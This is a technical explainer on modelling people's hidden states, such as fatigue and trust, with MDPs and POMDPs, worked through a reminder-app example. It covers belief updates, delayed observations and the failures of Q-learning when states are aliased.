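# Partially observable and fully observable models for AI agents that influence people

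## What are the two models, and what is the state when a person is part of the environment?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment whose changes depend partly on chance and partly on the agent's actions. The agent sees the full state of the environment before it acts. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only observations that carry some information about the state, and has to infer the rest. Both models come from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) presents them to artificial intelligence researchers with the example of a robot in a large office building, where the corridors look so similar that the robot can only estimate where it is.

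When the environment includes a person, part of its state is inside that person. An app that sends exercise reminders, a program that gives advice and a self-driving car that merges in front of the same commuters every morning all change the people they interact with. People come to trust the agent more or less, tire of its messages and form habits. These changes affect how they respond next time, and the agent mostly cannot see them. Hidden human state is anything in the person that affects later responses or rewards and that the agent cannot observe directly.

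The designer decides how much of a person to include in the model. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) uses separate variables for the person's condition before each encounter and the result of the encounter, because a good result now is weak evidence of the condition the person carries into the next task. It recommends including the components of that condition that matter to the role at hand and can be defensibly measured, rather than a complete inventory of the mind. The measurement requirement is practical advice, though, and doesn't determine what the state is, because fatigue lowers the number of replies even if nobody has found a way to measure it.

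### A reminder app as an MDP

To illustrate the definitions, suppose an app sends reminders to a user who is either receptive or fatigued. At each step, the app either sends a reminder or waits. A reminder earns a reward of 1 if the user answers it, which happens with probability 0.8 when the user is receptive and 0.1 when the user is fatigued. Waiting earns nothing. Each reminder fatigues a receptive user with probability 0.5, after the user has answered or ignored it. A fatigued user recovers only while the app waits, with probability 0.25 per step. *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (Trella, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) describes real counterparts, health apps whose notifications can burden users until their health outcomes decline and whose designers estimate the burden from the recent notification history.

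We assume for now that the app can see which condition the user is in. The problem is then an MDP, defined by a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states, here receptive and fatigued, and A is the set of actions, here send and wait. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. For example, T(fatigued | receptive, send) = 0.5. R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, which is 0.8 for a message to a receptive user and 0.1 for a message to a fatigued one. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

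T and R depend only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property, and it is a strong assumption to make about a person. Once the user is fatigued, how they became fatigued does not affect the model's predictions. If someone fatigued by forty messages recovers more slowly than someone fatigued by two, the two-state model is wrong, and the designer has to divide "fatigued" into finer states for the property to hold.

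A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this equals the expected total reward when the process has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step. The choice of γ bears directly on influence. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value, at γ = 0.5 for about a thousandth. A designer can therefore write fatigue into the state with great care and still, by setting γ low, end up with an app that takes almost no account of it.

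In an MDP with an unlimited horizon, some fixed rule that maps each state to an action is optimal. The agent needs no memory because the current state contains everything relevant.

### What changes when the app sees only the replies

If the app sees whether the user answered a message but not the user's condition, the model is a POMDP. A POMDP adds to the MDP a set of observations Ω, a rule for how they arise and an initial distribution b₀ over states. In the most common version, the observation depends on the state that the action leads to. In the reminder app, the user replies first and tires afterwards, so the reply depends on the user's present condition. Kaelbling and colleagues note that enlarging the state space converts such a model to the common form. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) avoids the conversion by using a single distribution P(s′, o | s,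 a) over the next state and the observation. For the app, this is the probability of the reply given the present condition, times the probability of moving to the next condition.

The app's history is everything it has observed and done so far. Its latest observation alone is a poor guide, because, as Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) explain in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, the last observation generally predicts future rewards less well than the full history does. A history grows without limit, however. The belief is what keeps the problem manageable: a probability distribution b over the hidden states, given the history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

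b′(s′) = Σₛ P(s′, o | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

where the denominator is the overall probability of seeing o and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The app only needs to track one number, the probability that the user is receptive. Suppose this is 0.5 and the app sends a message that the user doesn't answer. A receptive user stays silent with probability 0.2 and a fatigued one with probability 0.9, so the probability that the silent user was receptive is 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18. The message may also have tired a user who was still receptive, which halves the probability to 0.09. The app then waits. Each step of waiting moves a quarter of the remaining probability from fatigued to receptive, so the probability that the user is receptive rises to 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.91 = 0.32 after one step and 0.49 after two. The table compares this with the case in which the user answers.

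| Probability that the user is receptive | User stays silent | User answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the app sees the reaction | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| After the fatigue step | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| After one wait | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| After two waits | 0.49 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the app has observed nothing for two steps in either column, but the correct estimates differ by 20 percentage points. A memoryless policy, which chooses from the current observation alone, has to treat the two users alike. Even an answer lowers the app's estimate, from 0.50 to 0.44, because the message that prompted the answer may have used up the user's patience.

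In this example, sending a message is the only way to find out how the user is, and it also causes the damage. POMDPs can handle this without modification. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the framework does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since in general every action does both.

### Why a belief turns the problem back into an MDP

The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the observation, and the probability of each observation depends only on the current belief and the action. Beliefs therefore have the Markov property, and the agent always knows its belief because it computes it. So a POMDP is also an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for taking action a with belief b is the average Σₛ b(s) R(s, a).

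Let b be the probability that the user is receptive. Waiting earns 0 and moves b to 0.25 + 0.75b. Sending earns 0.1 + 0.7b on average. The user answers with probability 0.1 + 0.7b, which moves b to 0.4b / (0.1 + 0.7b); otherwise b moves to 0.1b / (0.9 − 0.7b). The app can observe everything in this description, but a continuum of states, from 0 to 1, replaces the original two. With more hidden states, the belief needs more dimensions.

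Kaelbling and colleagues explain that basing the reward on beliefs does not reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state. The beliefs come from a correct model of the world, so their probabilities are the true ones and the average reward over them is the true expected reward. This argument is sound, but it requires a correct model, and designers rarely have one for people. They have no correct table of how users tire and recover, and Trella and colleagues describe behavioural health and education as fields with few mechanistic models of any kind.

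Sinha and Mahajan treat the belief as one kind of agent state, which is a summary of the history that the agent updates at each step and uses to choose actions. The agent loses nothing by using an agent state in place of the full history if the state predicts the expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. The belief meets this condition, but a window of the last few observations and actions generally does not, although the agent can maintain the window without a model.

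### Changing, changed by the agent, out of sight

Three properties of a person's state are easy to confuse but mathematically distinct: it changes, the agent's actions change it, and the agent cannot see it. The state changes if T allows it to move to a different state. The agent's actions change it if T differs from one action to another. The agent cannot see it if the observations leave more than one state possible. Only this last property makes the problem partially observable, so an agent's influence on people is not by itself a reason to use a POMDP, and a problem may still need one even if the person's state never changes.

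A person's hidden goal is the standard example of a state that doesn't change. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, built a robot arm that helps a user pick up food with a fork. The user steers with a joystick, and the robot has to infer which bite the user wants. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how to model this by adding the goal to the state, having the transition function keep it constant, and treating the user's inputs as observations. Because the goal doesn't change, the belief update reduces to Bayes' rule.

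The feeding robot also shows why an agent should keep its whole belief and not just its best guess. A method that waited until it was confident of one goal helped only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold. Javdani and colleagues had the robot turn the fork and approach all the bites at once, which is useful whichever one the user wants. They assume that this help does not change the user's goal, which is reasonable over one mouthful but may fail in a long exchange. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) models a chatbot's user with a hidden intent that changes at each turn.

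In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant share a reward that only the person knows. These games were first called "hidden-goal MDPs", according to *AssistanceZero* (2025). That name can mislead, because the problem is partially observable for the assistant even if it sees every object in the room. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines what the person can see, but the choice between an MDP and a POMDP for the agent depends on what the agent sees of the person.

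Other hidden states change regardless of what the agent does. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) models users of a recommender system whose tastes and intents shift from round to round according to fixed probabilities. The recommendation affects the reward but not the user's next taste, which makes the problem what the paper calls "a specific case of POMDPs". The agent has to keep tracking the user because old evidence becomes outdated, but it doesn't have to plan for its own influence on the user's tastes. The model assumes that this influence is absent, and whether that holds for real recommendations is an empirical question.

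The reminder app belongs with the hidden states that the agent does change. So does the robot of Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, which clears a table with a human partner who can step in whenever the robot reaches for something. Trust θ is a single hidden number that moves with the robot's successes and failures, and it affects whether the partner steps in. The partner's decisions then become part of the environment. If x is the state of the table, a the robot's action, u the partner's response and e the robot's performance on that step, the transition function is

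P(x′, θ′ | x, θ, a) = Σᵤ π(u | x, a, θ) p(x′ | x, a, u) p(θ′ | θ, e)

where π is the partner's decision rule. A person thus enters the model in two places, as a hidden quantity that moves and as a source of behaviour that depends on it. Influence of this sort may be the purpose of the system. In *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026) the hidden state is a learner's skill, and the agent chooses physical cues in order to raise it.

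If the robot could read θ directly, the same equation would describe an ordinary MDP, however strongly its actions moved the partner's trust.

Real people combine these cases. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a user with imperfect memory, whose memory capacity and memory contents are both hidden, but only the contents change. An agent's action does not always cause the change that follows it. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) makes the person's next state depend on the agent's action, the person's own actions and outside influences. For example, a user who stops answering reminders may be tired of the app or on holiday.

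### Mixed observability

Almost all agents are better informed than the reminder app, and they usually observe part of the state exactly. *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability* (Ong, Png and colleagues) represents the state as a pair (x, y), where x is observed and y is hidden, and keeps a belief over y alone. The model is still a POMDP, but its belief has far fewer dimensions, which makes it easier to compute with. The paper's underwater vehicle has 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations, so a belief over the full state has 12,500 dimensions. If a pressure sensor and a gyroscope give the depth and orientation, the vehicle only needs a belief over the 100 positions.

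Models of people fit this form well. In the table-clearing task, the objects are visible and the partner's trust is hidden. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, study a robot car that merges repeatedly in front of the same human driver. The positions of both cars are visible, but the driver's strategy and impression of the robot car are hidden. The strategy weighs progress against safety and can shift within a single merge. The impression of the robot car as assertive or defensive builds up more slowly, over many merges. A driver who thinks the robot car will give way, for example, tends to push ahead. The impression affects the driver's actions only through the strategy, so the robot car has to infer it indirectly.

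Designers have to judge which quantities to treat as observed. Ong and colleagues would treat a robot's own position as known while it searches for an unseen target, because the small error in the position hardly affects what the robot should do. The same judgement arises when people report how they feel. Chen and colleagues had participants rate their trust from 1 to 7 after every object the robot handled, and modelled each rating as a noisy measurement of trust, which stayed hidden. A designer could instead have treated the rating as trust itself and included it in the state.

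## When does a delayed human response call for a partially observable model?

In the reminder app, users answer at once or not at all. Real users may read a message hours after the app sent it, and their fitness bands may upload a day's data overnight. The agent's newest observation then describes a past state, and the agent cannot see the present one. Often, this delay doesn't require a POMDP. If the state eventually reaches the agent, the agent can add its own records to the newest observation to form a larger observed state, which reduces the problem to an MDP. This generally fails if the state stays inside the person and never reaches the agent.

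### Kinds of delay

If a user rates the morning's fatigue in an evening questionnaire, the app observes the state late. If the app queues a message that the phone displays two steps later, the action takes effect late. Liotet, Maran and colleagues (2022), in *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, point out that the two cases are equivalent if the delay is constant. In both, the agent has to choose an action for a state it has not yet seen. The time the agent takes to compute an action has the same result, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, note that only the total delay matters.

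A single action can also affect several later steps, as a meal affects blood sugar for hours. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) shows that this case too becomes an MDP once the state includes enough past actions.

Late rewards raise a different problem. Suppose a fitness app sees everything relevant about its user, but its reward is the weight the user has lost by the end of the month. The difficulty is working out which of the month's actions earned that reward, which is called credit assignment. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, prove that counting each reward only when it arrives, over a longer horizon, leaves the expected total of every policy unchanged. A late reward therefore doesn't change which policy is best, though it does make learning harder.

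Some observations never arrive because the phone was off or the user skipped the questionnaire. The agent's actions can also affect later steps through something it never observes, such as the user's patience.

### A constant delay

Suppose the agent sees the full state, but always k steps late. At step t it knows the state sₜ₋ₖ and the actions it has taken since. Together these form the augmented state

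xₜ = (sₜ₋ₖ, aₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ₋₁)

One step later, the agent drops the oldest action, adds the newest and receives the state sₜ₋ₖ₊₁. Only that state is uncertain in advance, and its probability is T(sₜ₋ₖ₊₁ | sₜ₋ₖ, aₜ₋ₖ). Since xₜ contains both sₜ₋ₖ and aₜ₋ₖ, the augmented state has the Markov property. The expected reward also depends only on xₜ and the new action. To compute it, the agent starts from sₜ₋ₖ, applies the transition function k times to get a belief about the present state, and averages the reward over that belief.

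Once the agent knows sₜ₋ₖ and the actions since then, earlier events don't help it predict what follows. The best rule based on xₜ therefore does as well as any rule that uses the whole history.

For the reminder app with a delay of one step, there are four augmented states.

| User's condition one step ago | App's last action | Probability that the user is receptive now | Expected reward for sending now |
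|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive | Wait | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Receptive | Send | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Fatigued | Wait | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Fatigued | Send | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The app can always determine which row it is in, so it can use an ordinary MDP even though it cannot be certain of the user's present condition in the second and third rows. The reply to the last message adds no information here, because it depends on the condition one step ago, which the app has now observed. With a longer delay, recent replies give clues about conditions the app has not yet observed, so the designer has to include them in the augmented state. Liotet and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that each reward arrives together with its state.

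Augmentation preserves the best policy under the delay, but that policy may still earn less than the best policy without the delay. Liotet proves that longer delays lower the highest attainable return. However, Chen, Meng and colleagues show that the agent loses nothing if transitions are deterministic, because it can calculate the present state exactly. They also construct a two-state problem in which the only reward comes at one step and depends on matching the action to the state. With a delay of d steps, the agent gets the information it needs just in time, but with a delay of d + 1 it has to guess and is wrong half the time. So a small increase in delay can greatly reduce the return if the information then arrives too late for the decision.

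The cost of augmentation is size. The number of augmented states is

|S| × |A|ᵏ

which is 2 × 2ᵏ for the reminder app. That gives 4 states for a delay of one step and 64 for five. If the app decides every hour and sees the user's condition a day late, there are 2 × 2²⁴ = 33,554,432. With three kinds of message to choose from as well as waiting, there are about 563 trillion. But an app that decides once a day and sees the condition a week late needs only 256. The growth depends on how many decisions fall within the delay, not on how many hours it lasts.

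Chen, Meng and colleagues distinguish the effect of this growth on planning from its effect on learning. Planning is NP-hard in general even for constant delays, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. The amount of data needed for learning grows much more slowly. Their algorithm's regret is the reward it loses while learning, compared with the best policy possible under the delay. This regret grows with the square root of |S| × |A| and only polynomially with the delay, because the algorithm only has to learn how one state leads to the next. The list of recent actions follows from its own choices. A learner that treats every augmented state as unrelated to the others doesn't have this advantage.

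### How learners perform with and without the augmented state

In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020) tested how much a single missing action matters by training Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, on a simple simulated control task in which every action took effect one step late. For a constant delay, this is equivalent to seeing the state one step late. SAC performed almost at random when given only the usual observations, but it learned the task when given the augmented state, which includes the pending action. Without the pending action, the learner cannot distinguish between situations that look identical but lead to different next states.

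Longer delays cause problems even with augmentation. Lee, Kim and Han (2026) compared several methods on simulated robots in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*. The table gives average returns for a running robot. Without any delay, SAC achieved 8,608.

| Method | Delay of 5 steps | Delay of 10 steps | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ignoring the delay | −276 | −281 | −262 |
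| SAC with the augmented state | 2,131 | 946 | 111 |
| Method of Lee, Kim and Han | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 |

These averages cover all of training, so they reflect slow learning as well as poor final policies. At a delay of 20 steps, the augmented state contains everything the agent needs, but SAC cannot learn to use it in the time allowed.

Lee, Kim and Han start from merging augmented states that imply the same belief about the present. This is exact when transitions are deterministic, but people are not deterministic, so merging can lose information in the reminder app. Suppose the app learns each user's condition and replies two steps late. One user was receptive two steps ago and has received two messages since. Another was fatigued, received one message and was then left alone for a step. Both are now receptive with probability 0.25. If the app waits, then after its next observation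 that probability will be either 0.63 or 0.25 for the first user, but is certain to be 0.44 for the second. Merging the two users' states discards this difference in what the app will learn. Lee, Kim and Han bound the loss from approximate merging, and their practical version still worked under moderate random disturbances.

Other methods predict the present state and act on the prediction. A model that predicts one step at a time builds each prediction on the last, so its errors accumulate. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict all the unseen states directly. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a similar predictor on logged data and tests it with fixed and random delays of up to 16 steps. Learning from logs is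 attractive when the alternative is to experiment on users. According to *Mind the Execution Gap* (2026), other methods correct the learning procedure for delays that are random or partly hidden.

The agent can also learn from the true state after the fact. In SAC, one network (the actor) chooses actions and others (the critics) evaluate them during training. López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, gave the critics the true states, recovered from later observations, while the actor still received delayed observations. This raised SAC's score on a pendulum task from 0.18 to 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1 that covers delays of up to 16 steps. It improved results on six of eight tasks, some of them very slightly, and the agent still did poorly at the longest delays. A health app could train this way if its users reported their condition later, but it would still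 lack that information when it had to choose an action.

All these experiments use simulated machines, whose state can change a great deal in a few steps. If a person's fatigue or trust changes slowly, an old observation of it remains roughly right. Liotet and colleagues show mathematically that the state is easier to predict when it changes less per step. They also report that dSARSA, a method that acts only on the last observed state, performs well in practice because it credits each reward to the action that produced it. The near-random result at a one-step delay therefore shows what can happen, but it can't be used to estimate the loss to expect with people.

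### Random delays and missing observations

A problem with random delays can also be modeled as an MDP if the agent can tell how old its information is. Ramstedt and colleagues include in the state the latest observation, the current delays and the last K actions, where K is the longest possible total delay. Chen, Meng and colleagues use the last state seen, the actions since then and the number of steps without a new observation. A simpler solution is to hold every observation until the longest possible delay has passed, which makes the delay constant. Lee and colleagues found that an agent that does this performs almost exactly as it would under a constant delay of that length. However, the agent then ignores newer observations that it has already received.

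The MDP fails if the agent does not know which of its actions have taken effect. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025) studies an agent that sends commands over a network and cannot see which are still in transit. Those commands are part of the state, so the problem is a POMDP. The agent sends a table of actions with a row for each possible arrival time, and the receiving system uses the row that matches the actual arrival time. This method did better than assuming the worst-case delay on all but one of the simulated tasks, and on that task the difference was within the normal variation.

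An app that sends a phone notification has a record of when it sent the message but may have no record of when the user read it. If the app receives read receipts, the designer can add the reading time to the observed state. Otherwise, the app cannot distinguish a user who ignored the message from one who hasn't seen it.

If some observations never arrive, the augmented state consists of the last state the agent observed and all its actions since then. It can keep growing until another observation arrives, which makes the earlier history irrelevant. Chen, Meng and colleagues prove that learning remains efficient in this case, provided that observations go missing independently of the state and the agent knows when one is missing.

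That independence is doubtful for people, since a tired user is more likely to skip a questionnaire about tiredness. The augmented state can still be sufficient, because its length records how many reports have not arrived, but the agent must treat each gap as evidence of fatigue. A designer who fills the gaps with the last reported value or an average discards that evidence and makes the most tired users look less tired than they are.

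### When the state never arrives

When observations are late or missing, the agent eventually observes the true state and can discard what came before, but an app that only ever sees replies never observes the true state. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) uses a causal diagram to explain the consequence. The hidden state produces each observation and also carries over to the next hidden state, so a path through the hidden states connects an old observation to a future one, bypassing all the observations in between. In general, the Markov property then fails no matter how many past observations the designer adds.

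Old observations don't always matter much, though. In the earlier example with one message, the reply still made a difference of 20 percentage points to the app's estimate after two steps of waiting. Each further step shrinks the difference by a quarter, so it is down to 2 points by the tenth step. It never reaches zero, but an app that discards replies after ten steps of waiting loses very little information about fatigue.

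Sometimes the agent can reconstruct the carry-over effect without any observation of the person. Suppose that messages build up a dose D, which fades over time:

Dₜ₊₁ = λDₜ + Aₜ

Here Aₜ is 1 if the app sends a message and 0 if it waits, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the dose remains after each step. If the user's fatigue is a fixed function of D and the designer knows λ, the app can calculate D from its own log and add it to the observed state. The model is then still an MDP, even though the effect of a message may last for weeks. HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk, uses such a dose variable.

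A counter works less well if chance strongly affects how people respond. In the reminder app, the same message tires one user and not another. If users start with a 0.50 probability of being receptive, a counter puts all of them at 0.58 after one message and two waits, whereas a belief also takes into account whether each user replied.

Differences between people cause a more lasting problem. Suppose that half the users recover from fatigue with probability 0.45 per step of waiting and the other half with probability 0.05, so the average is still 0.25. Four steps after becoming fatigued, a fast recoverer is receptive with probability 0.91 and a slow one with probability 0.19. The fast recoverer answers a message sent at that point with probability 0.74 and the slow one with probability 0.23, but a model that uses only the counter predicts 0.48 for both. If the user answers, the probability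 that they recover fast rises from 0.50 to 0.76, so past replies improve predictions even when the counter is known. A user's recovery rate is a fixed hidden state, like the goal of the feeding robot's user. Even very old replies therefore give information about it, which isn't true of a passing bout of fatigue. If the app could measure each user's rate, the designer could add it to the observed state and remove this problem.

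### Three questions to ask in order

The designer can first check whether the history improves predictions of the next observation or reward, beyond what the current observation and action provide. Shi and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. They fit one model that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and another that predicts the previous observation and action from the current ones. If the process is Markov, the two models' errors are unrelated, so related errors mean that the past contains information about the future that the present lacks.

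*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly observations violate the Markov property. A flexible model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and the score measures how much two earlier steps reduce the remaining error. Mysore tested it on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. When the velocities were hidden, the score was 0.42 on data from a trained agent but only 0.002 on data from an agent acting at random. A low score under one policy therefore doesn't guarantee that history will be useless under another.

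The score is also unreliable. When Mysore added increasingly persistent noise to the observations, the score rose as intended in 7 of 16 combinations of task and algorithm and fell in 8. The failures occurred mostly in tasks with few observed variables, where the flexible model absorbed the noise pattern before the score could reflect it. This is a serious limitation for behavioural data, which often have few variables per person. *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier paper by Mysore, builds a score from correlations across longer time lags, but these capture only linear relationships.

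Even if history improves prediction, it helps the agent only if it could change the best action. In the reminder app with γ = 0, only the current step counts and sending beats waiting whatever the user's condition, so a better estimate of that condition has no value. Chen, Meng and colleagues generalize this comparison in their bound on the reward lost to delay. One term is the average reward from choosing the best action in each possible state, minus the average reward from the best single action. It is zero if the same action is best in every state the agent considers possible. Another term measures how much the delay changes which situations the agent ends up in. For the reminder app, the first term is zero for any γ, and knowing the user's condition has value only because a message affects later steps.

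Finally, even if history would change the best action, a bounded summary, such as a short window of recent observations, may hold what matters. In CartPole with hidden velocities, an agent that saw only the current positions scored 43, while one that also saw the two previous observations scored the maximum of 500.

Shi and colleagues choose the window length by adding past steps until their test no longer rejects the Markov property. They applied this method to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes, divided into hourly steps, with blood glucose, meals and exercise as observations and insulin doses as actions. The test rejected the Markov property for windows of one, two and three hours, but not four. They also learned policies with windows of one to ten hours, and the four-hour policy had the highest estimated value, at −52.6 compared with −90.8 for one hour. The carry-over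 here is largely physical, and six people are too few to show how much patients differ. The test also assumes that people are independent copies of the same process. If they differ in lasting ways, their past behaviour helps identify them, and the test may reject every window even if nobody's hidden state ever changes.

Failing to reject the Markov property is weaker evidence than rejecting it, because the test can miss a hidden state, especially with little data or a long window. Shi and colleagues tried the test on a simulated problem in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and hears correctly 70% of the time. No window makes this problem Markov. At a 10% significance level, the test rejected the Markov property well over half the time in almost all settings, but it sometimes failed to. If the test still rejects the property at the longest window the designer is willing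 to use, Shi and colleagues recommend a POMDP or another model that does not rely on the Markov property.

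## What goes wrong when a hidden human state is treated as observed?

A designer who finds a POMDP too complicated can treat the latest observation as the full state and use ordinary MDP methods. Suppose the reminder app records whether the user answered its most recent message, so the record can change only after another message. The designer treats answered and silent as the two states and has the app learn from experience when to send. As the calculations below show, the app learns to send a message at every step. Its user stays fatigued and answers one message in ten. An app that alternated between sending and waiting, regardless of the replies, would get almost twice as many answers.

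### One action for different states

Two states are aliased if they produce the same observation. For example, suppose the app sends a message on every second step and the user ignores one. When the next message is due, the user is receptive with probability 0.30 and fatigued with probability 0.70. If the app could tell these states apart, it would message receptive users and let fatigued ones recover. Since it observes only that the user ignored the last message, it has to treat both states the same way, so it either messages fatigued users or skips receptive ones.

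Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, show how much reward an agent can lose when it treats a hidden state as observed. In their example, two states look identical to the agent but require different actions. In each state, the right action earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action earns −R and leaves the state unchanged. A coach would face a similar problem with a trainee who needs hard work and rest in turn but looks the same either way.

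A deterministic memoryless policy always takes the same action here, because there is only one observation. It earns R at most once and −R at every step after that. The table gives the discounted returns for R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Right action in each state, with the state seen | 10 |
| Alternate between the two actions (worse starting state) | 8 |
| Choose either action with probability 0.5 | 0 |
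| Always take the same action (better starting state) | −8 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss, because R can be any number, but raising R only changes the scale. A comparison with the lowest possible return, −10, is more informative because it shows that the best deterministic memoryless policy does almost as badly as any policy could. MDP methods can therefore get much worse even when the state is only slightly hidden.

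Aliasing can also be harmless. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, prove a lower bound on the loss that limited memory causes. They multiply the loss from a wrong action by the probability of reaching a situation where that loss arises, and by the agent's remaining uncertainty about which situation it is in. The agent's current observation can reduce this uncertainty, so an agent that can tell the right action from that observation alone needs no memory.

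In one example, an agent has to guess the position of a target that moves around a circle. At some steps a sensor reports the position, and at others it reports only the latest movement. Suppose the sensor makes no errors, the circle has K positions and the agent has B bits of memory, where 2ᴮ divides K. The agent then loses a fraction 1 − 2ᴮ/K of the reward available at the movement-only steps. With eight positions and two bits, it loses half of that reward.

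The general version of the bound is always zero for the reminder app, because it subtracts one bit from the remaining uncertainty and a choice between two actions involves at most one bit. The app's actual loss is still above zero and has to be calculated directly.

### Values that depend on how the data were collected

Q-learning is a standard method for learning a policy from experience. It keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the return from taking action a in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves this estimate towards

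r + γ maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′)

where r is the reward received and x′ is the next state. In an MDP, any policy can collect the data, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues prove that this is no longer true if x is only an observation. With a fixed data-collecting policy, the estimates settle at values that satisfy

Q(x, a) = Σₛ P(s | x, a) [R(s, a) + γ Σₓ′ P(x′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′)]

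Here P(s | x, a) is the share of cases in which the hidden state was s, among cases in the data with observation x and action a. It depends on the policy that collected the data.

Suppose the reminder app's designer wants to know how often users answer a message after ignoring the previous one. Three apps with fixed schedules would produce the following long-run data from identical users.

| Schedule | Users who answer after ignoring the previous message |
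|---|---|
| Send at every step | 10% |
| Send at every second step | 31% |
| Send at every third step | 46% |

From the third schedule's data, the designer might expect almost half of these users to answer a repeated message. If the app then starts sending a message at every step, the answer rate falls to 10%. The estimate was correct for users who had gone two steps without a message, which never happens under the new policy.

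Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, describe the same problem in recommender systems, where the hidden state is the user's satisfaction. A new policy changes how satisfaction develops, but the old log doesn't reflect this change. They point out that more data cannot remove the resulting error, because the error comes from how the system represents the user.

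The way data is collected can have a large effect on the final policy. In *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024) ran Q-learning on a problem with six hidden states and two observations. They used three data-collecting policies, which differed only in how often they chose each action. The learned policies earned 0, 1.064 and 2.633, and the last figure is the best that any fixed deterministic rule based on the current observation can achieve. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) finds that the learned values still depend on the data-collecting policy in a variant of Q-learning that can produce random policies.

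### Why waiting and asking look useless

No choice of data rescues Q-learning in the reminder app. A wait earns nothing and leaves the record of the last reply unchanged, so after silence the estimates settle at

Q(silent, wait) = γ max{Q(silent, send), Q(silent, wait)}

If waiting had the higher value, this equation would reduce to Q(silent, wait) = γ Q(silent, wait), which makes the value zero for any γ below 1. Sending sometimes earns a reward and is never penalized, so its value is above zero. Sending therefore has the higher value. The same argument applies after an answer, so the app learns to send every time.

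Waiting lets fatigued users recover, but the recovery happens in the hidden state. Q-learning values a wait using only its immediate reward and the next recorded state, and the recorded state is "silent" both before and after the wait. When a recovered user answers a later message, Q-learning credits only that message.

Singh and colleagues give a general version of this problem. Two observations lead to the same third observation, with no immediate reward. After one, a reward of 2 reliably follows a step later, and after the other it does not. TD(0), the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, gives both observations the same value because it updates an observation's value from the next reward and the value of the next observation. Methods that also use rewards from several steps later can distinguish them. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, one such method, sarsa(λ),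 often finds very good memoryless policies in problems where Q-learning does poorly.

Better credit assignment would still not give the reminder app a good deterministic rule. If the rule is to wait after silence, the app waits forever because the record still shows "silent" at the next step.

If a model treats the person's state as observed, actions that reveal that state can also look useless. Suppose the app can use a step to ask the user how they are. The user answers truthfully, and may recover during that step just as during a wait. The app could ask until the user is receptive, send two reminders and then start asking again. On average, the reminders earn 0.8 and 0.45 and the questions take 3.25 steps, so the app earns 1.25/5.25 = 0.238 per step. Without questions, it can earn at most 0.197 per step.

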